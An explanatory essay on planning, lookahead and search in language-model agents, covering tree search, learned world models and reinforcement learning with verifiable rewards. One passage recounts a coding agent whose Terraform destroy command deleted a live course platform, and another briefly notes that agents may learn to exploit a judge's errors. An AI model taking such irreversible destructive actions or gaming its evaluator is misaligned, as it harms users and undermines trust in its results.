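# How planning and lookahead in language models could lead to autonomous goal pursuit

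## What planning, lookahead and goal pursuit mean

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing a sequence of actions by reasoning about which states of the world they lead to and whether those states meet a goal. Planning relies on lookahead, which means estimating the later consequences of an action before choosing it. Programs have done both for decades in chess, logistics and robotics. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text one small piece at a time, and nobody built a planner into them. Since 2023, developers have connected these models to browsers, code and servers, and have begun to give them goals to carry out as well as questions to answer. How far a model can pursue such a goal without a person spelling out each step depends partly on planning and lookahead, and partly on other abilities that people often confuse with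 them.

### A planning task

Researchers describe a planning task by its initial state, the available actions, how each action changes the state, and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London. Suppose the truck and the package both start in Paris, with the package on the ground. (In the paper, the truck already carries the package at the start, although the plan still begins with loading it.) The truck can drive between the two cities, load a package that is in the same city, and unload a package it carries.

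A state here consists of two facts: where the truck is (Paris or London) and where the package is (Paris, London or on the truck). That makes six states. The effect of an action is a function, which Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, writes as $s' = \gamma(s, a)$: taking action $a$ in state $s$ gives the new state $s'$. A plan is a sequence of actions that turns the initial state into one that satisfies the goal:

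truck in Paris, package in Paris → *load* → truck in Paris, package on truck → *drive* → truck in London, package on truck → *unload* → truck in London, package in London

A planner is an algorithm that finds such a sequence. This quickly gets hard as problems grow, because $K$ options at each of $N$ steps give $K^N$ sequences (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*). The truck problem has only six legal sequences of three actions, and one of them delivers the package. Ten options over twenty steps give $10^{20}$ sequences. Corrêa and colleagues use block-stacking problems whose plans can exceed 1,000 steps. No program can list every candidate in problems that long, so planners search by generating some sequences, scoring them and keeping the best.

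Checking a finished plan is much easier, because a program called a verifier only has to apply the actions in order and see where they end. Corrêa and colleagues ran the verifier VAL on every plan that a language model gave them.

### Policy, value estimate and world model

Most of the remaining terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) introduce them in the first chapter of *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook.

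A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. The truck's policy could be a table with six rows, such as "if the truck and the package are both in Paris, load the package" and "if the package is aboard and the truck is in Paris, drive." A driver could follow that table without predicting anything. Another policy might involve a long search before every move. So knowing that a system has a good policy isn't enough to tell whether it plans.

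A value estimate is a number that predicts how well things will turn out from a given state. Accurate estimates reduce how far ahead a system needs to look. If each action subtracts one point until the package arrives, the starting state is worth −3. Loading the package leads to a state worth −2, while driving off empty leads to one worth −4 because the truck has to come back. A system with these estimates needs to look only one step ahead, where it compares −2 with −4 and chooses to load. A poor estimate, such as one based only on how close the truck is to London, would lead it to drive off without the package. With no estimate, it would have to follow the branches to the end to tell them apart.

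The third ingredient is a world model, which is whatever the system uses to predict the state that follows an action. For Sutton and Barto, planning is any method of choosing actions by considering what might happen before it does, and this requires a world model. The alternative is to repeat what worked before. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, choosing by simulation is slow and takes effort for people but works in unfamiliar situations, while choosing by habit is fast but requires past experience.

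A classical planner starts with a perfect world model written in a formal language, but nobody supplies one for a company's servers. A language model can fill the gap by predicting the next state in words, but *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) points out that this is slow and takes a lot of computation when a system has to compare many futures. The paper proposes a much faster learned predictor, which did well on problems from its training but little better than chance in unfamiliar domains.

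### Whether a text generator can plan

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. This looks like the opposite of planning, so many people have the intuition that a next-token predictor can only improvise. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) separates the good arguments for this intuition from the bad ones.

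Writing one token at a time is no obstacle in itself. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any whole sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(r_1, r_2, \ldots) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid r_1 \ldots r_{i-1})$$

So a good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts, including one made up entirely of excellent plans. (People also type their plans one letter at a time.)

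A common objection is that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token has an independent 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error within 200 tokens is over 86 percent. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but think such errors are failures to execute a plan. The model may still have learned a good plan, and a wrapper that detects errors and backtracks could recover it.

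"The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction" argues that standard training can keep a model from learning to plan, and that no wrapper around the model can fix this afterward. Its test is a puzzle in which several paths lead outward from a central point and only one reaches the goal. The model receives a list of all the connections, the start and the goal, and has to output the path. Only the first step needs lookahead, since after that each point has a single onward connection. The puzzle is easy to solve by tracing the path back from the goal. But in standard training the model sees the correct path so far whenever it predicts the next point, so it can get nearly every step right by looking up the onward connection. Once it has learned that shortcut, it gets too little signal to learn the first step. Two different model architectures, the Transformer and Mamba, failed on new puzzles of the same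 kind they had trained on.

Training models to predict several tokens at once solved the puzzle in some settings. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had models run several internal steps ahead before choosing a token, which greatly improved their performance on mazes and Sudoku. The puzzle also requires the model to answer immediately. A model that first writes out its reasoning, as current models do, could trace each path and then choose.

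A model might also plan in its internal activations without writing the plan in its text, which researchers call latent planning. Reading future tokens off a model's activations is not enough to show that it is planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, where an observer could read off many future tokens even though the task requires no planning. Evidence of planning would have to show that a representation of the goal causes the model to write the words that lead up to that goal.

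### From text generator to agent

On its own, a language model returns text and stops. The harness is the software around it that runs its loop, tools, memory and recovery from errors. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how this works in OpenAI's coding tool:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model generates either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder.
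3. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

A system is an agent if it observes, chooses an action, acts and observes the result. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs the process, from workflows, in which a programmer has fixed the order of steps in advance.

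Bolin treats "agent" and "harness" almost as synonyms, while Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, reserve "agent" for the model and its prompting. It is clearest to call the whole running system the agent and the software around the model the harness. Chen and colleagues, who surveyed 1,547 papers, report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, so the distinction matters for assigning credit.

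AutoGPT made the idea popular. Toran Bruce Richards released the program in March 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) counts it among the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously. According to *DANA* (2024), AutoGPT listed the tasks needed to solve a given problem, worked through them, and split any task it could not do at once into sub-tasks. It also tended to get stuck repeating a sub-task it had already tried, so having a loop and a task list was often not enough for it to finish anything.

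### Finding a plan, carrying it out, keeping to the goal

AutoGPT's trouble suggests that "can it plan?" is too coarse a question, because it covers three abilities: finding a plan, carrying it out and correcting it when something unexpected happens, and sticking to the goal over the whole job. A system can have any of these without the others.

Planning and goal pursuit can occur separately. A route finder plans a route but does not drive it. A driver following that route steers around a parked van without having chosen the route. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees all winter without comparing possible outcomes.

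Nau distinguishes planning, which is deciding what actions to perform, from acting, which is deciding how to perform them. Acting is nearly trivial in a warehouse where robots follow bar-code stickers on the floor, because engineers have made the surroundings predictable. A robot fetching something from another room has no advance information about the kind of door it will meet, so its plan stays partial until it gets there. Chen and colleagues call an agent's actions coherent when they stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Agents lose coherence when they forget an earlier decision, drift to a different goal or declare a half-finished job done. The risk grows with the task horizon, which is the number of dependent steps a task requires.

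*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* (Grigorev, 2026) shows how a sound plan can go wrong in execution. Alexey Grigorev was moving a website to Amazon's cloud using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes servers and keeps a file recording which ones exist. That file was still on his old laptop, so Terraform treated the existing servers as missing and began to create duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Then he gave it the archive from the old laptop, and the agent swapped in the old file, which described a different system, a live course platform with two and a half years of student work. The agent proposed Terraform's destroy command, he let it run, and it deleted the platform. Amazon restored the database a day later.

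Grigorev still considers the migration plan reasonable, and nothing in his account suggests that the agent had stopped trying to remove duplicates. The agent wrongly predicted what one command would do because the file it used as its world model described the wrong servers. Claude had earlier advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he overruled it.

### A running example: moving a website by Friday

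In a similar but simpler job, a team tells an agent to move its website to a new host by Friday. In the initial state, the site runs on the old host and its domain name points there. If asked, the team would say the goal is for visitors to get a complete, working site from the new host, with nothing lost, but the instruction leaves most of that out.

Google's *Changing your hosting* recommends an order: copy the site and test it, change the domain's DNS records (the directory entries that tell browsers which server to contact), watch the traffic on both hosts, and shut down the old one when its traffic reaches zero. It also suggests shortening the time for which internet providers remember the old records, at least a week in advance. An agent that gets the job on Monday cannot do that and meet the deadline. It has to accept a slower changeover, miss Friday or ask. At every stage there are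 choices that a person would otherwise make:

| Step | What a person would otherwise decide |
|---|---|
| Interpret the request | Whether email and old archives move too, and whether Friday matters more than a clean move |
| Choose a plan | Whether to switch everything at once or try the new site at a temporary address first |
| Get access | Which passwords and permissions the job justifies |
| Copy the site | Which files and databases belong to it, and what to do about changes made during the copying |
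| Test | What counts as working, and which faults can wait |
| Change the DNS records | Whether to go ahead now or hold off |
| Watch the traffic | Whether a problem is bad enough to switch back |
| Shut down the old host | Whether anyone still depends on it, whether a backup exists, and who approves the deletion |

Getting access is an instrumental subgoal, an aim adopted because it helps achieve another one. Nobody asked for the passwords for their own sake. Lookahead matters most for shutting down the old host, because the team can undo nearly every step before that. The right-hand column shows human direction, meaning the goals, limits, judgements, approvals and corrections that people supply. An agent that works alone has to guess these or do without them.

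People disagree about what would make such an agent reliable. Some would add explicit search software that has the model propose several courses of action, scores them and backtracks from the bad ones. Others expect models to learn to plan reliably through training, and cite the planning that recent models already do in their written reasoning. Researchers who doubt that a model can reliably check its own plans want a separate program or a person to check each plan before anything runs. And some people would limit what any planner can do alone, however good its plans are. Grigorev, for example, now lets the agent draft the change, then reads it and types the command himself.

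## The case for adding explicit search to a language model

Proponents of adding explicit search argue that, without it, a language model agent never compares where its options lead. It takes the most plausible next step, looks at the result and repeats. This usually does no harm, because the step that looks best usually is. But some steps look like progress and cause the task to fail, and an agent can only distinguish them from good steps by working out what would follow. Proponents therefore think a model needs a procedure around it that explores several possible sequences of steps before it acts.

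### A two-step trap

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Each action has a score for how good it looks now and leads to a result with its own value.

| Action | Score now | Value of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A greedy chooser, which always takes the action with the highest score now, picks A. A chooser that looks one step further picks B, whether it counts only the results (1.0 against 0) or adds both columns (1.3 against 0.8).

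In the website move, A might be to point the domain at the new host on Monday, which looks like most of the job. B might be to spend Monday testing the copy at a temporary address. If the copy can't reach its database, A gives every visitor a broken site.

Language models do fall into such traps. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Starting with 4 + 9 looks just as sensible, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. When GPT-4 wrote out its steps in one pass, it solved 4 percent of the puzzles. About 60 percent of its attempts could no longer reach 24 after the first step.

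Yao and colleagues then put a simple search around the same model. Their program prompted GPT-4 for several possible first steps, had it rate whether each could still reach 24 ("sure", "maybe" or "impossible"), kept the best five and repeated this for the next step. This solved 74 percent of the puzzles. Dropping bad first steps early helped more than making many attempts. When the researchers drew 100 separate solutions per puzzle and counted a success if any was right, GPT-4 solved only 49 percent.

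### Monte Carlo tree search

Tree of Thoughts kept a fixed number of options at each level. Many later systems use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that comes from game-playing programs. It grows a tree of possible futures one branch at a time and spends most of its effort on branches that have turned out well so far. Each round has four stages:

1. **Selection.** The program starts at the current state and follows branches already in the tree. At each fork it uses a formula that favors actions with good results and actions it has rarely tried.
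2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a state it has not explored, it asks the language model for a few plausible next actions and adds them to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It plays on from there for some steps, with the model predicting what each action would bring about. A judge then scores the outcome.
4. **Backpropagation.** It passes that score back to every action on the path, and updates each action's average score and its number of visits.

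After a set number of rounds, the program picks an action, for example the one with the best average. In the trap above, a few rounds through A would each return 0 and a few through B would each return 1, so the averages would soon outweigh the initial estimate favoring A.

The language model can do three jobs in this procedure. It can propose actions, so that the search doesn't have to consider every possible one. It can serve as the world model by predicting what each action would lead to, and it can supply the value estimate by judging the results. One model can do all three jobs, or a designer can divide them among separate modules. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (Liu, Arumugam and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner with separate modules for proposing actions, predicting states and evaluating them, and three more for breaking up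 the task, catching errors and coordinating the other modules. Other software can also take over a job. For example, if a program can test the outcome, the model doesn't have to judge it.

The usual selection formula is

$$\text{score}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}}{N_a}}$$

Here $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average result of the simulations that went through action $a$, $N_a$ is the number of those simulations, and $N_{\text{parent}}$ is the number of visits to the state where the action is chosen. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favors actions it has rarely tried.

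Say the program has visited a state 10 times, with $c = 1.4$. It took action A six times, with an average result of 0.5, and action B four times, with an average of 0.6:

$$A: \; 0.5 + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{6}} \approx 1.37 \qquad\qquad B: \; 0.6 + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln 10}{4}} \approx 1.66$$

The search tries B next, because B has both the better average and fewer visits. If B's average stayed at 0.6, the search would choose B four times in a row, and each visit would shrink B's bonus. On the fifth round, A would score about 1.43 against B's 1.40, so the search would try A again. This helps keep it from dismissing an action that did badly at first through bad luck.

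Hao and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2023 with a system called Reasoning via Planning. In this system, one model predicts both the next state and the reward, according to *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) extended the search to agents that act and receive outside feedback, and added a step where the model reflects on its attempts.

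### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious argument for search. They argue that a model reasoning step by step chooses greedily, so better reasoning will not turn it into a planner. They support this with three propositions, each about a rule that scores actions by how good they look now.

The first generalizes the trap. If the rule prefers A to B in some state, one can construct an environment in which A leads to no reward and B leads to an arbitrarily large one, so there is no limit to how much the greedy chooser can lose.

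The second concerns beam search, which keeps several partial plans at each step and drops the rest. Suppose it keeps eight, and the first step offers nine useless actions that each score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The search drops the good action at that step and never recovers it. A search that keeps a hundred plans fails in the same way if there are a hundred and one useless actions.

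According to the third, looking one step beyond the action under consideration, where the reward for B appears, is enough to collect the whole reward in an environment like the first one.

These proofs are correct, but they show less than they seem to. They allow the score to have nothing to do with what happens later. If the score were an accurate value estimate, the greedy chooser would take B and need no search. The paper's appendix also turns the same trick against lookahead. If a system looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, one can place every reward just out of its sight, so that it loses at least

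$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for a single step. Over 21 steps, a system that looks three steps ahead can miss five such rewards. So there is a worst case for every fixed depth, and only experiments can show how often real tasks contain traps that a few steps of lookahead would avoid.

Wang and colleagues tested this on knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items. Answering a question means starting at one item and following the right links to another. Every question came with a piece of the network that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a wrong answer.

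Their own method, FLARE, uses Monte Carlo tree search with three features that they consider the minimum for planning. It looks ahead by running 16 simulations of up to three steps each for every decision. It uses the scores of whole simulated paths to evaluate the first action. It then takes only that action and plans again from the new state, so it can change later steps if its forecast was wrong. The language model proposes up to eight actions at a time and scores the simulated paths by comparing them.

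The experiments compared FLARE with a greedy chooser, a beam search that kept eight plans, and a simple two-step lookahead. The results below are for ComplexWebQuestions, whose questions mostly take two to four links to answer. The accuracy figures are averages across four language models and two agent frameworks.

| Method | Correct answers | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
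|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8% | 56.3% | 5.2% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 72.4% | 11.1% |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5% | 24.7% | 21.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 29.6% |

The first decision mattered most. All the methods did about equally well when the researchers forced them to start with a correct action, and all failed when forced into a trap. FLARE's remaining errors came mainly from too little exploration, going around in circles or stopping too early.

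The trap rates require some caution because the researchers labeled an action a trap only if it ranked near the top on the step-by-step score and led to a bad outcome. A chooser that follows that score will therefore pick many traps. The accuracy figures do not have this problem, and they show that lookahead helped.

The larger problem is with the premise, because the greedy method in these experiments scores the available actions one step at a time and takes the highest-scoring one. A model that writes out its reasoning before acting can instead write "if I switch the domain now and the database is broken, visitors will see errors," and then choose to test first.

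Another experiment in the same paper supports this doubt. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent finds and uses objects through text commands, FLARE completed 77.8 percent of the tasks. A model trained through reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4 percent, a difference of less than one task out of 200. Wang and colleagues credit the thinking model with partial lookahead. Both methods did much better than an ordinary prompted agent, which completed 61.3 percent, but explicit search had almost no advantage over trained reasoning.

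The models were also small or old. The default was Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and the strongest was GPT-4o. FLARE also helped GPT-4o, raising its accuracy on ComplexWebQuestions from 58.2 to 73.6 percent in one framework and from 68.6 to 78.8 percent in the other. But neither Llama 3.1 nor GPT-4o was trained to reason at length, and the claim that "reasoning" is greedy most needs testing on models that were.

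### Search outside and inside the model

Board games offer a cleaner test of what search adds, because their rules are exact and their results are easy to score. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of chess, Connect Four, Hex and a chess variant with shuffled starting positions. Given a position and a move, the model writes out the new position. It also lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning after each, so it can serve as a world model, value function and policy.

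In external search, a separate program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls the model at every new position. In chess, the program did not need a game engine to enforce the rules, because the model tracked the board itself. If the program could not parse the model's output, it gave that branch a value of minus infinity so that the search would avoid it.

More search made for stronger play. These are the chess ratings within the researchers' own tournament, on the Elo scale:

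| Simulations per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1367 |
| 100 | 1435 |
| 250 | 1542 |
| 500 | 1592 |
| 1,000 | 1633 |
| 2,000 | 1707 |

Under the usual Elo formula, the 340-point gap between the top and bottom rows means the version with search would score about 88 percent against the version without it. From 250 simulations on, each doubling added between 41 and 74 points, so each gain took twice as many extra simulations as the one before. Schultz and colleagues also converted these ratings to a public scale, on which the best version reaches 3209. They warn that this figure is inaccurate because the public ratings come from fast games, and their search was too slow to play at that speed.

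In internal search, the model does the whole search in one response, without an outside program. The researchers wrote out search trees as text, including the moves considered, the replies and the values passed back up the tree, and trained the model to produce such trees itself. In one position, the model first gave the highest value to a move that did not win, but it switched to the only winning move after writing out the best three lines one step further. When asked for trees of a given depth and width, it produced the right shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions. It played better when it had room for larger trees.

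This weakens the contrast between search and reasoning. A search procedure can start as a separate program and end up as something the model does in its own text, which is close to what people hope to get from reinforcement learning on reasoning. The internal version has a practical limit because the entire search tree has to fit in the model's context window, so the researchers left their largest trees out of training.

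Chess is also a favorable test for both kinds of search. The model predicted the next board correctly at least 99.6 percent of the time, even in random positions that would never come up in a real game. It learned to estimate the value of positions from labels produced by Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. No comparable source of labels exists for a task like moving a website. Schultz and colleagues say that how to design good value estimates for general conversation is an open question, and their own model could not converse because it was trained only on games.

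### Looking ahead in less predictable settings

Outside games, a system first has to learn what its actions do. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to take a state and an action and predict the next state in words. They trained it on expert demonstrations and on an agent's own attempts at household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, all simulated in text.

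Before each real action, the agent decides how many steps to imagine. For an obvious action it can choose zero. Otherwise it proposes an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two repeat this for the chosen number of steps. The agent then reviews the imagined future for signs of progress or trouble and chooses what to do, which may differ from the action it first proposed. It imagines only one future rather than searching a tree of alternatives.

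The researchers used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the household tasks with Qwen3-8B, an agent that alternates written reasoning with actions succeeded 19.3 percent of the time, while Reasoning via Planning, which uses tree search, succeeded 28.6 percent of the time. Imagine-then-Plan reached 41.4 percent without training the acting model. With training, it reached 88.6 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for the best competing method in the main comparison. But on unfamiliar science tasks, the tree search outperformed the untrained version of Imagine-then-Plan, 27.1 percent to 19.9 percent, and on the shopping tasks, the tree search did worse than the agent with no search.

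In the most informative test, the researchers made the agent imagine the same number of steps every time. Success rose up to three steps and then fell. The further ahead the model predicted, the less accurate the facts in its imagined states became, because each prediction built on the errors of the previous one. Past three steps, the agent increasingly based its plans on wrong facts about the household.

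Letting the agent choose its own depth gave better results at lower cost than any fixed depth, and also beat choosing the depth at random. In the trained version, the reward for each step teaches it to be sparing:

$$r = r_{\text{env}} - \lambda_K K - \lambda_{\text{step}}$$

Here $r_{\text{env}}$ is the reward from the task, $K$ is the number of steps imagined, and the two $\lambda$ terms are small penalties, one for each imagined step and one for each real step. The agent learns to look ahead only where it predicts that the gain in reward will exceed the penalty.

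The quality of the world model depended more on training on these households than on size. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without that training, was noticeably worse at predicting for the untrained agent than the small models that had it. This is a problem for the website agent, which is dealing with a company's servers and has no collection of past attempts to learn from.

### Too many futures and an unreliable judge

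Ten options at each of six steps make a million sequences. At one second per sequence, trying them all would take more than eleven days, and the website has to move by Friday. The search therefore depends on the model to generate the right candidates. With eight options at each of three steps, FLARE has 512 possible sequences and simulates at most 16 of them per decision. If the model never generates the option of testing the site at a temporary address, the search can't find a plan that includes it.

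Proposing fewer options does save a lot. Wang and colleagues report that FLARE used about 21,000 tokens with its limit on candidate actions, and that without the limit it needed about 61,000 to reach similar accuracy. Wei and colleagues suggest that researchers report such costs with a rough formula:

$$C \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

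$P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ the number of tokens, first for the model that proposes steps and then for the model that judges them. $C_{\text{verify}}$ is the computation used by any outside check. A judge ten times the size of the proposer uses ten times as much computation per token, so careful judging leaves less computation for deep search. Across the surveyed studies, spending 20 to 30 percent of the computation on judging worked well.

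An inaccurate judge harms a search more than a slow one does. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5 percent of bad plans. If a search goes through 20 bad plans and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge approves at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. The search then picks that plan because it has the highest score. Wei and colleagues cite cases in which more search lowered accuracy for this reason. Wang and colleagues add that an agent planning against an outside judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors.

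Search therefore helps most where a program can check the result. In mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a number or run a test, Wei and colleagues find that tree search commonly improves results by 10 to 40 percent over taking the model's first choice at every step. For open-ended writing, search adds little to a good ordinary answer, and on easy problems it mostly wastes computation. The website move is an intermediate case, because a program can check whether each page loads but can't as easily check whether anything the team would have wanted to keep is missing.

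### Exploring without a tree

*MANGO* (Tong, Di and Zhang, 2026) describes a more efficient way for agents to explore large websites when looking up information. Most agents start at the homepage and follow links from there. MANGO first collects up to 1,000 of the site's pages, adds results from a Google search, and picks about 20 promising pages to start from.

It then gives each of those pages a probability distribution for how likely the page is to lead to the answer, based at first on how well its text matches the question. With the setting that worked best in tests, the best match starts with an expected chance of 80 percent and the worst with 20 percent. In each round, Mango draws a random number from every page's distribution and sends the agent to the page with the highest draw. The agent can take up to 10 actions from there. If it makes no progress, the expected chance for a page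 that started at 80 percent drops to about 67 percent, which makes other pages more likely to be chosen in the next round.

Tong and colleagues compared this with a version that used Monte Carlo tree search from the same starting pages, with the same limit of 100 actions. Mango completed more tasks with all five language models on both sets of tasks, by 5.2 to 17.1 percentage points. With GPT-5-mini, for example, it completed 63.6 percent of the tasks on one set, compared with 46.5 percent for tree search. Even a version of Mango that drew its starting pages at random from the site did better than tree search with every model except the smallest.

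The researchers attribute this to the many actions tree search needs to build its tree and estimate the value of each branch. In chess those actions are simulated and use only computation, but here each one was a real click that used up the budget.

This result is serious evidence against tree search when actions are tightly limited, but it does not support relying on the model alone. Mango also runs an explicit procedure outside the model, which tracks the options and allocates effort among them. It also relies on the agent being able to open any page of a website at any time and read the wrong page without doing damage, conditions that many tasks lack.

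### Actions that cannot be undone

To compare two actions by trying both, an agent has to return to the state where it chose between them. It can do that in a game, in a simulator and mostly when reading web pages, but not after sending an email or deleting the only copy of a database.

In ALFWorld, some actions that looked sensible made the task impossible to complete. Wang and colleagues found that FLARE delayed the first such error longer than the simpler methods did. Liu and colleagues likewise motivate Imagine-then-Plan by pointing to agents that discover a mistake only after making it. An agent therefore most needs to foresee the consequences of its actions when it can't learn them by trial and error.

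An agent can avoid doing damage while it searches by simulating actions with a world model. The search is then only as good as the model, and the household tasks in Imagine-then-Plan show how quickly its predictions can degrade. An agent can also experiment on a copy. The website agent can restore a backup to a test server, run the whole move there and see what fails. This takes time and money, and the copy won't have live visitors or incoming email, but the results come from real software. Replanning after every action, as FLARE does, limits the harm from a bad forecast about later steps, but it can't undo an action the agent has already taken.

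Search would not have saved Alexey Grigorev's course platform, because a tree search working from the wrong server file could have approved the destroy command no matter how many times it simulated it.

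## The case that training teaches models to plan in their own reasoning

The designer of a search program decides in advance how many options it considers, how far ahead it looks and when it gives up on a branch. Some researchers would leave these decisions to the model. They expect that if developers give a model hard problems and reward it for every correct result, it will learn to propose an approach, test it, drop it and try another, all in the reasoning it writes before answering. Such a model would not need a separate search program.

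The board-game model learned to write out search trees from examples, but on this view a model can learn to plan without them. Attempts in which it happens to catch a mistake get more reward, so training makes it catch mistakes more often. Supporters can also point to recent GPT and Gemini models, which rival specialized programs on formal planning problems.

### Learning from results that a program can check

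Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers started from a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and showed it no worked solutions during this training. The method goes like this:

1. The training program picks a problem whose answer a verifier can check, such as a math problem with a known result or a programming task with tests.
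2. The model writes several separate attempts, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. The attempts differ because the software picks tokens partly at random.
3. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It ignores the reasoning.
4. The training program compares each attempt's reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem.
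5. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek had the model make 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, updated it, and repeated this 10,400 times, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts.

For step 4, DeepSeek used a formula that scores each attempt relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

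Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is called the advantage. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad\qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

The update makes every token in the two successful attempts more likely and every token in the six failures less likely. Successes get a larger advantage when they are rarer; if only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would be +2.65. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

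To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, the algorithm limits each update. It maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio within the stated bounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a successful attempt stops earning credit once it has become 20 percent more likely. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself.

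### Why checking and backtracking can pay off

Suppose the model checks its work in four of the eight attempts, and both successes are among those four. The advantages of the attempts with checking add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 2 \times 0.58 \approx +2.3$, and those of the four without checking add up to −2.3. The update therefore favors checking, although the verifier does not test for it and the formula has no term for planning.

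Backtracking helps for a similar reason. If an approach works 30 percent of the time, and the model can detect when a try has failed, at least one of three tries within the same text will succeed $1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66$ percent of the time. A model that can't detect its failures gains nothing from backtracking, because it can't identify the right answer and stop there.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that had only this training, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math competition. Its responses grew longer during training, and it increasingly reconsidered its steps and tried alternatives. An intermediate version interrupted its solution to an equation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

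The finished DeepSeek-R1, which also learned from example conversations and human preferences, reasons longer on harder problems. On 2024 math competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It solved 61.8 percent, while GPT-4o, which wasn't trained to reason this way, solved 24.7 percent with about 711 tokens per problem. Giving GPT-4o more attempts didn't close the gap. On the AIME, taking its most common answer out of 64 only raised its score from 9.3 to 13.4 percent. DeepSeek's explanation is that separate attempts can't build on each other, whereas a model that reads its own earlier text can avoid repeating a mistake. The two models differ in other ways too, so training may not account for the whole difference.

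### DeepSeek's failed attempt with tree search

DeepSeek first tried to do this with Monte Carlo tree search. Its researchers had the model break its answers into smaller parts so that a search could explore different continuations. A value model guided the search by scoring partial answers. The researchers then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

DeepSeek describes two problems with the search. First, there are exponentially more ways to continue a text than a chess game. Capping the number of continuations made the search manageable but could leave it stuck on mediocre solutions. Second, the search relied at every step on a value model to judge half-finished reasoning, and such a model is hard to train. AlphaGo, the Go program that inspired the experiment, improved because its value model kept improving, and DeepSeek could not reproduce that with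 text.

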